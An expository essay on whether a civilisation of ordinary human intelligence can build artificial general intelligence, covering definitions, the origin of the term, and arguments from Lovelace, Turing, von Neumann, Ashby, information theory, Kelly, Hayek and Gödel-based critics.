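# Could a civilisation no smarter than ours build general artificial intelligence, and what would count as the real thing?

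## What is in dispute, and what do the words mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability across intellectual tasks, usually measured against human ability. Computer scientists have wanted to build it since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now name it as their goal. Some people doubt that humans can succeed, arguing that only makers far more capable than people could build a machine with a person's general intelligence. Others reply that evolution, which has no intelligence, produced human minds, and that automatic training already produces programs that beat their programmers at games.

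The dispute is about whether people of ordinary human ability can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and what would count as AGI. Two people can agree on every fact about what engineers have built and still disagree about whether humans can build AGI, because they mean different things by the term.

The chatbots of 2023 ran on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue whatever text they receive. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in an essay that AGI had arrived, because such models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another longtime researcher in the field, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports both views. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig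 are right about the word, humans had built general intelligence by 2023, so a civilisation no smarter than ours can do it. If Bach is right, those programs don't settle whether it can. The same dispute over the word was bound to arise when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is good at only one kind of task. Examples are AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

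AGI is harder to define because researchers disagree about the test for it. Shane Legg offers a usable starting point in the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), where he sets the minimum at an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He chose typical people because a lower bar would admit machines that fail at things almost anyone can do, and a much higher one would exclude many humans, whom everybody takes to have general intelligence.

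In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave a lasting definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creativity in science, wisdom and skill in dealing with people. He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. The vague part is "much smarter", and Legg has said that every definition he has tried to write has some significant problem.

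The civilisation in question is humanity as it is, with its books, computers and institutions. On Bostrom's definition, it is a *non-superintelligent civilisation*, even though its members together produce far more than any of them could alone. He estimated in the late 1990s that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers to produce, but he declined to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain, since nobody can, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

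### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), and it had nothing to do with a research programme. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, was warning that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or planning a battle. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in such work.

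AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad, human-level abilities. According to Goertzel (2011) in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had worked for him earlier, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

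Legg's recollection matches this. He told Google DeepMind that Goertzel wanted to write about the old dream of thinking machines, when a typical system did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Legg suggested putting the word "general" in the name if generality was the point. He too says that nobody in the group knew of the 1997 paper.

Other accounts credit the term differently. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel was no longer sure whether Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, had suggested it. Voss said in an interview published by the chip company Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. The accounts agree on the occasion and roughly on the year, and Goertzel credited Legg without hesitation when he wrote his down in 2011. The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General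 Intelligence*, came out in late 2006 according to the publisher's record, although Goertzel usually gives 2005. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century. The ambition is that old, but neither Goertzel nor Legg knows of any use of the name before Gubrud's.

Goertzel dropped the term "Real AI" because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. A chess program, for instance, is not fake AI. The same objection applies to "true AI", which suggests a test without specifying one. The main alternative at the time was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a strong chess player like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis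 of John Searle's about whether a computer could really have a mind.

Goertzel knew that the name he chose had faults. He conceded that no real-world intelligence is ever totally general, and "intelligence" itself is so poorly defined that Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of it. Legg had meant AGI as the name of a field of study, but people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of object, which needs a definition. Legg had not supplied one, and he now thinks that may have been a mistake.

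### What the doubters claim

People who doubt that humans can build general artificial intelligence may be making any of several claims. The *superior-maker claim* is that nothing can make a thing more intelligent than itself. The *understanding claim* is that people cannot build a mind until they understand how minds work. The *threshold claim* is that only makers above some level of ability can build general intelligence, and that humans may be below it. These claims are easy to confuse because they are all used to conclude that we can't build it, but they are true or false for different reasons.

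The superior-maker claim is that nothing can be more intelligent than its maker. In symbols, if x makes y, then I(y) ≤ I(x), where I(x) is the intelligence of x. The rule would apply to a civilisation of geniuses as well as to ours. Read literally, it rules out humans building a superintelligence but allows them to build human-level AI, since a product may equal its maker. Ruling out AGI as well requires a stricter version, in which the maker must be more intelligent than the product.

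The mathematician I. J. Good took the opposite view in 1965. His argument, which Gizmodo quotes, starts from a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than humans can, and better ones than itself. If Good is right, the superior-maker claim is false. But his argument assumes the first such machine already exists, so it doesn't show that humans can build it.

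The threshold claim fits in that gap. It compares the maker's intelligence with a fixed level, T, regardless of how intelligent the product is. A civilisation above T might build minds greater than its own, which then build greater ones still, as Good expected, but a civilisation below T would never build the first. So a person can accept everything Good wrote and still hold the threshold claim. It is also the hardest of these claims to test, since nobody has proposed a way to measure T except by trying to build general artificial intelligence.

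The understanding claim concerns knowledge, which can grow, so if it is true, humanity faces a delay, perhaps a long one. Its best-known source is a 2011 article by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, who argued against Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman AI would transform the world by 2045. They used the analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because "we also need to know how everything functions together" (quoted in Khanna and Khanna, *Reaching the Singularity*). Allen's full argument was less strict than the understanding claim, though. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he saw three ways to get the necessary software: gain a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicate brains somehow, or create something equivalent from scratch. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't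 Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology already lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

How much understanding the claim demands also matters. Douglas Hofstadter, in a passage reproduced in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, distinguished understanding how brains work in general, as a mechanic understands car engines, from knowing every detail of any one brain. A builder might need only the general understanding.

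### How people make a current model

All of these claims assume something about how a maker works. We naturally picture an engineer who works out how each part should behave and then builds it. Some AI projects did work that way. Bostrom described one of them, CYC, an encyclopedia-like store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade. He thought it unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and looked instead to machines that would learn as a child does. Today's leading systems do learn, but not much like children.

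Engineers begin with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. The engineers feed the network text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the text reads "the kettle began to boil" and the network gives "boil" a probability of 0.1 after "to", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. With a probability of 0.6, the penalty would be about 0.5. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the penalty and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

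Nobody teaches the network what a kettle is, but it predicts text about kettles better if it has learned something about them. The same goes for grammar, or for the number that follows "37 × 4 =". Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas regards predicting text as a special task for this reason. A chess engine also trains on one task, but it only has to learn chess, whereas predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world.

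Developers usually then show the model examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each problem and is trained on the scores. A program or another model scores the attempts, for instance by running a piece of code to see whether it works. Say the model makes eight attempts at a coding problem and two pass. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average score is 0.25. In one common method, the algorithm adjusts the weights according to how far each attempt is from that average. The passing attempts are 0.75 above it, so their steps become more likely, while the failures are 0.25 below it, so their steps become less likely. The developers supply the problem and the scoring rule, but they don't supply a solution and may not know one.

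The finished model only turns text, images or sound into more output. To make it do things, developers wrap it in a harness, ordinary software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop may go on for hours. The notes matter because the model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so anything it needs to remember has to be in the text it reads.

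A good harness makes a large difference. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese column on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, notes that scores on the same set of questions could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the progress in the last couple of years came from things other than scale, in particular the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. He called this "really symbolic AI", meaning the older kind in which people write the rules. He is partly right, because people do write harnesses, but the loop mostly runs whatever commands it receives, and the trained weights determine those commands.

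People write the training procedure, choose the data and the problems, and build the software around the model, but they do not write the abilities that result and often discover them by testing. When ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, put GPT-6 Astra into abstract games without telling it the rules or the goal, the model developed its own shorthand for recording positions and planning moves. According to Huxiu, nobody had taught it that notation.

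This makes the word "maker" too unclear for the superior-maker claim. The maker of a language model might be the few hundred engineers who designed its training, the millions of people who wrote the text it was trained on, or the training process itself, which has no general intelligence to speak of. The claim is most plausible if the maker is all the writers together, because no present model is sure to exceed their combined knowledge. But the writers, like Bostrom's scientific community, are not a single intellect, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than the whole group.

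## Must a maker be more capable than what it makes?

The best-known reason for thinking that a machine cannot outdo its maker comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of L. F. Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, an account of a mechanical computer that Babbage had designed but not built. In a note she added to it, she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

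Lovelace was writing about one machine. If what she said is true of every machine, then no machine can do anything its makers do not already know how to do, and the superior-maker claim looks safe. But she also expected the engine to lead to new knowledge indirectly. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she says it would probably influence science because putting mathematics into a form the engine could handle would give people new insight into the mathematics.

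### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers, answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that her lack of evidence that a machine could think for itself did not show that no machine could. Babbage's engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other machine of the same broad kind, including one that learned, if such a machine is possible.

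Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to him rather than to the machine. He argued more usefully that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assuming, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the program will do. So Lovelace's sentence is true if it means that people write the rules, but it supports the superior-maker claim only if it means that people also know the results, which is often false.

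Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a human in typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

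Turing didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared this with evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine, as is true of the engineers who train language models today.

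Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. So in 1950 he could show that Lovelace's objection does not rule out a machine that surpasses its makers, but he had no example of one. He also raised a possibility that helps the other side. An atomic pile below a critical size damps any disturbance, while a larger one amplifies it. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces less than one idea in return, and that animal minds definitely are. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and admitted that the analogy was no argument.

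### Von Neumann's machines that build machines

Two years earlier the mathematician John von Neumann had described a different kind of critical level. He began with the intuition behind the superior-maker claim. If machine A builds machine B, it seems that A must contain a full description of B and the equipment to read and follow it, so B should be simpler than A. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

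In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948 and published in 1951, von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on paper to explain how a machine can build another as complex as itself. It sits in a reservoir where parts of about a dozen kinds float around. One component, A, builds whatever an instruction describes. Another, B, copies instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the new machine, makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. Together, the three components form a machine called D. If D receives an instruction that describes D, it builds another D that contains a copy of the instruction and can do the same.

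A machine that contains a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having A follow the instruction as a plan and B copy it without interpreting it, so the instruction never has to describe itself. If the instruction describes D together with some other machine F, the assembly reproduces and also builds F. An accidental change in the part about F then produces a different machine, F′, without stopping reproduction, and the offspring inherit the change.

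Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain minimum level of complication can make only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves, "or even construct higher entities". This contradicts the general rule that a product must be simpler than its maker. But he saw nothing mysterious in a fixed constructor building something larger and more complex than itself, because the extra complexity is already in the instruction. He did not explain who or what would write the instruction for a more intelligent machine.

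Von Neumann's minimum level is the same kind of idea as the threshold claim, but it gives that claim little support because the level is very low. In his 1952 talk *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch passed on an estimate that specifying a machine at this level takes about as much information as one full-sized protein molecule can carry. Bacteria and people are both well above that. Von Neumann was also describing complication, which he admitted he had not yet defined rigorously, and a very complicated machine need not be intelligent.

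### Ashby's chess player

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had an answer to the question of where better instructions might come from. In the year of McCulloch's talk, Ashby (1952), in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, took the case of a designer who is a mediocre player and has no winning strategy to put into the machine. His solution was to let the machine find one by trial:

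1. The designer gives the machine the rules of chess and a way to tell a win from a loss.
2. A random source sets, and later alters, whatever inside the machine determines its choice of moves.
3. The machine plays.
4. If it does well, its internal state stays as it is. If it does badly, the random source disturbs that state and the machine tries again.

The early games are nearly random and mostly bad. Over many games, the machine keeps the settings that win, and the designer need not know which settings they are or why they work. McCulloch thought such a machine could even work out the rules, provided its opponents refused to go on after an illegal move. It might at first wrongly conclude, for example, that nobody may move two pieces at once, until an opponent castled.

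Ashby's argument concedes to the critic that the builder alone does not account for the machine's skill. According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an introduction to a group of his papers, Ashby concluded that the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information. The extra skill comes from the results of thousands of games. A defender of the superior-maker claim could reply that the games are therefore part of the maker, but then the claim would have no bearing on what a person of limited ability can build.

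In 1956 Ashby extended the idea from chess to problem-solving in general. His paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* treats intelligence as the power to select the right answer from the possible ones. He argued that producing possible answers is easy. A correct equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a set of 50, is one of about 2⁷³ possible strings, so about 73 binary digits can encode it. Ashby calculated that if we read each molecule's turns to the left or right as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce all the wrong equations. A child who learns mathematics produces fewer of the possible equations, because she stops writing down the wrong ones.

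Ashby argued that a designer can use a little selection to set up a process that does far more selection. He was answering Lovelace's objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared this objection to what a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine can give out more work than the man working it puts in. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace nevertheless drives a whole factory without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Similarly, a man who hesitates between two plumbers and decides to call Green makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a choice of about 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power 15.6 is roughly 50,000.

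The example is a little too easy, because somebody had already compiled the directory. A machine facing an unsolved problem has nowhere to look up the answer. Ashby's Homeostat was closer to that situation. It had four connected boxes that disturbed one another, and it had to hold four needles steady at the centre. Whenever the needles drifted, the machine changed its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles settled. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would work. He hoped larger machines would solve economic problems, but keeping needles steady is much simpler than that, and he knew that a search of that size might take far too long.

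### How feedback shortens a search

Whether trial and error takes too long depends mostly on what the builder learns from each trial. Suppose a device has twenty on-off switches and works in only one of their 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the builder can test only whether the whole device works, she will need about 524,000 trials on average, even if she never repeats a combination.

Now suppose she can test each switch separately. She tries the first switch in one position, learns from the result whether to change it, and then does the same with the next. She finds the right combination after at most 20 tests, though she is no cleverer than before and knows no more about how the device works. The search is faster because each test rules out half of the remaining combinations, whereas each failure in the first search ruled out only one in a million.

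In a more extreme case from Ashby's paper, a thousand components each have a hundred possible values. That gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try at any conceivable speed. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby also noted that the search cannot take less time than writing the answer down in binary, which takes 20 digits in the example of the switches. Turing had similarly observed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of them. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times.

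Most real problems fall between these extremes, because the parts affect one another. An aggressive opening may lose games for a chess player with a weak endgame and win them for one with a strong endgame, so testing the opening alone can mislead. Ashby thought chess was especially awkward because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position. Search is much easier where small changes have small effects, because the machine can measure whether it is getting closer to a solution. Engineers rely on this when they train a neural network, because the algorithm can calculate whether to raise or lower each weight instead of having only a single score for the whole network.

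A maker doesn't need to be better at a task than the machine will be, but she does need a test that detects partial improvement, and enough time and computing power to run it. In chess, the rules supply the test. Researchers don't agree on what general intelligence means, so it is less clear what should supply a test for it, and a bad test would select for the wrong thing just as efficiently.

### A limit from information theory

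There is also a mathematical version of the superior-maker claim. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to describe them than to list them. If a program f runs on an input x, the complexity of its output obeys

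K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the shortest descriptions of f and x can join them into one program that runs f on x, and that program produces the output. So if f takes 10,000 bits to describe and x takes 5,000, the output may be billions of bits long, but its complexity is at most 15,000 bits plus the constant.

The inequality is correct, but it would support the superior-maker claim only if greater intelligence always required greater complexity. AlphaZero is a counterexample. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short. The inequality therefore implies that the trained network contains hardly any more information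 than those few pages of code, at least if its random numbers also come from a short program. Yet its weights take up megabytes, and it plays better than any human.

Kolmogorov complexity gives this odd result because it leaves out how long a program takes to run. By that measure, the AlphaZero algorithm and the network it produces after thousands of hours on specialised chips are nearly the same thing. For anyone with limited computing power they are very different, as knowing the rules of chess is from knowing how to win. Turing warned in 1950 against assuming that a mind given a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

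Finzi and colleagues propose another quantity, epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that learner. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the output looked random to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power and learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are equally short, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much a learner can learn from its output.

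Computation does not always create something useful, as rules 15 and 30 show. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to language models that train on their own output, and finds that this material must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity does not guarantee that a model will do well at any particular new task.

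Researchers argue that a model trained on human writing can do more than match the writers, contrary to a common belief. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. A model that predicts the murderer's name from the clues has to do some detective work that the author never did. The researchers built a simple version of this task using sequences in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before. They gave the model some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The model learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the sequences contained no procedure for doing this.

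Complexity can also increase without any gain in ability. In his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's. A few million random changes to the simulated biology would greatly increase the complexity, but nobody would expect them to improve the organisms.

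In any case, the input x in the inequality includes the trillions of tokens of text that engineers feed to a language model, so the limit on the output's complexity is far above the complexity of anything the engineers wrote. Random numbers from a physical source raise the limit further. They contribute no skill, but they give the selection process new things to try. Ashby suggested using a noisy vacuum tube as the source, to answer the objection that all the variation in his machine came from its designer.

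Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that computable methods able to predict a very wide range of sequences must themselves be highly complex. A very short program with no outside input can't produce such a method, because a program's output can't be much more complex than the program and its input combined. AlphaZero does not conflict with this, because it only plays board games. So complexity doesn't guarantee ability, but the most general abilities require a good deal of it. This counts against deriving general intelligence from a page of equations, but it is not much of an obstacle to a civilisation that can supply the complexity from libraries full of text.

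### Bringsjord's classes of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, argued in 2012 that computation theory rules out machines far more intelligent than humans. David Chalmers summarises the argument in *The Singularity*, his reply to critics of an earlier paper. Ordinary computers belong to a class that Bringsjord calls M2. They can compute anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Machines in this class cannot solve some problems, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians can describe a hypothetical class, M3, that could solve such problems. Bringsjord argued that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3, and that ordinary AI can therefore never lead to AI far beyond the human level.

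The last step fails because, as Chalmers replies, intelligence in the usual sense is not the same as computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to M2, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that humans are near the top of M2, so it may also include systems much more intelligent than us. Chalmers also doubts the claim that members of M2 cannot create members of M3. The theory limits what a machine can produce by calculation from digital inputs. If there are physical processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an ordinary computer that can act on the physical world might build a device that uses them.

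Bringsjord also argued that humans are already in M3 while AI is confined to M2, which would rule out even human-level AI. Chalmers sees little reason to put humans in M3, and he rejects the attempts to prove it from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. If humans are in M3, then nature contains the necessary processes, and engineers might learn to use them, though we may never find out how to reproduce them. But nobody has shown a person reliably solving a problem that no computer could solve. And if Bringsjord were right, a far more capable civilisation limited to ordinary computers would fail too, so his argument doesn't support the view that humans in particular are not clever enough.

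### Kelly's threshold

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks this may be the problem. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his website The Technium, is the clearest statement of the threshold claim. Kelly accepts that "up-creation", his word for making something with greater powers than its maker, does happen. Evolution, which he calls a very dumb process, produced human minds, and schoolchildren use calculators that are thousands of times better at arithmetic than they are. He therefore rejects the claim that a maker must be more capable than what it makes.

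Kelly argues, however, that a mind needs "a certain threshold density of mind" to create a superior one. A frog could not write software to guide an artificial frog's head towards flies, and even a chimpanzee probably could not create a mind. We assume, without proof, that we are above the threshold. Kelly suspects we believe this because we can vaguely imagine a greater mind and confuse that with being able to build one. He suggests that, on a cosmic scale, our ability to create minds may be little better than a chimpanzee's.

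The frog shows that some makers are too limited to build a mind, but it doesn't show whether humans are below the threshold, just above it or far above it. Frogs can't build calculators either, and humans have been building them for centuries. Unlike frogs, humans can write down what they learn, run experiments and pass the results on to people who will continue the work.

Natural selection, Kelly's own example, produced minds without having one, so the threshold of intelligence can't apply to every process that creates intelligence. It might apply to makers who have to design a mind part by part, or to makers who have to set up a process of selection and supply it with a good test. A frog can do neither. Humans have often done the second, but that doesn't settle whether they can do it for a mind as general as their own.

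Kelly's evidence from the history of AI is now out of date. He described the record of up-creation by humans as "negative and bleak", a long list of expensive failures with one promising result, IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He discounted even that, because Kasparov had lost the second game partly from shock, convinced that a human was behind one of the machine's moves. That doubt doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which taught itself to play at a superhuman level without any human supplying its strategy. AlphaZero is still a narrow system, so Kelly could say that it is no more a mind than a calculator is. But he can no longer cite decades of failure as a reason to expect more failure.

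Kelly ends by saying that we have no evidence that every possible mind can be up-created from ours. That remains true despite later progress. He is arguing against optimists who expect humans to build a greater mind, which builds a still greater one, and so on without end. But AGI requires only one machine with roughly the abilities of a person. Humans could build that even if they could not reach most possible minds, directly or through their machines.

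## Must people understand the mind before they can build one?

Even if humans are above Kelly's threshold, they may not yet understand minds well enough to build one. Such ignorance is often temporary. In 1850 nobody knew how parents passed traits to their children, but today biologists edit genes. Several thinkers have argued, however, that people can never understand the mind, because they would have to use the mind to do it. If that is true, and if nobody can build a mind without understanding it, then humans will never build one, but both conditions are open to dispute.

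### Can a brain explain itself?

A popular saying holds that "if the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..." O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, and dated the remark to about 1938. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson. O'Toole points out that the saying bears on one approach to AI, working out how the brain operates and copying it. Even if the saying is true, it doesn't count against methods that don't try to copy the brain.

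The saying also assumes that one brain has to do all the understanding. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the thousands who design one understand it between them, using drawings and computers for what they cannot remember.

The economist Friedrich Hayek offered something closer to a proof in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He argued that the brain explains a thing by classifying its parts to build a model, which it uses to work out how each part would behave in different circumstances. He measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a classifying apparatus's complexity by the number of classes it can respond to differently. If objects vary in ten yes-or-no properties, any one object belongs to at most ten of the classes, but an apparatus needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different responses to tell all the possible combinations apart. Similarly, a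 machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond differently to many lengths, even though each object has only one.

Hayek concluded that an apparatus can explain only things less complex than itself, and therefore that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. The same limit would apply to a more complex brain, even if it could explain ours.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the number of properties one object has with the number of different objects the apparatus can handle, and these are different kinds of count. Hayek compared them because a good model must also cover situations that have not arisen. That is fair, but it limits what a brain can do alone, and people don't have to do all their explaining in their heads. A system can also contain a full description of itself, as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine does, although it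 is hard to work out what such a description implies in every case.

Hayek thought people could not explain the brain in detail but could explain the principle on which it works, just as someone may know exactly how waves form and travel without being able to predict the shape of a particular ocean wave. He added that, "paradoxical as this may sound", knowing the principle might enable people to build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose designers know the rules but not the answers, as Turing had also pointed out.

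Hayek argued that people can fully explain only what is simpler than they are. This limits what they can build only if we add the understanding claim, that makers can build only what they can fully explain. Together, the two claims imply that nobody can build a mind as complex as their own, which is close to the superior-maker claim. Hayek rejected the understanding claim.

The philosopher Colin McGinn has suggested that humans may lack the concepts needed to explain the mind. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to anything that its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand, as a rat's mind is presumably closed to the theory of electricity. Introspection tells us about consciousness but nothing about neurons, and observing the brain never reveals consciousness. McGinn argued that neither method can lead us to whatever connects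 the two. He thought the connection was perfectly natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

His argument is about consciousness, which Legg's minimum standard for AGI does not mention. It also doesn't support the idea that makers must understand what they make, since parents produce conscious beings without knowing how brains give rise to consciousness. If AGI did need to be conscious, engineers might also achieve that without understanding how, although they would then have trouble telling whether they had succeeded.

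### Gödel's theorem and the limits of machines

Another group of arguments comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough that a computer can check every step of a proof. A computer that proves theorems by following a fixed program amounts to such a system. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved.

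Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every proof, so that facts about what a system S can prove became facts about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly when S cannot prove it. If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is only arithmetic. But that would amount to proving the opposite of G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't make the system complete, because the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

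The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can equal a human mind. If someone claimed that a machine did, he would construct that machine's version of G. The machine cannot prove this statement, but Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that it is true, so he can do at least one thing the machine can't.

But Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much too. To beat the machine, Lucas must know that it is consistent. He might well know this about a small textbook system, but he could hardly know it about a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician, since he would have to rule out every contradiction that might follow from millions of instructions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument.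 Turing made a related point in 1950, when he noted that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and rebuilt it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that everything mathematicians do to establish truths follows some algorithm, F, and that they know F is their method and proves only truths. They would then know that the G for F is true. But F cannot prove it, so F cannot be their whole method. Penrose inferred that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. He also argued that they use no algorithm at all, and that the brain must depend on physical processes that no computer can imitate.

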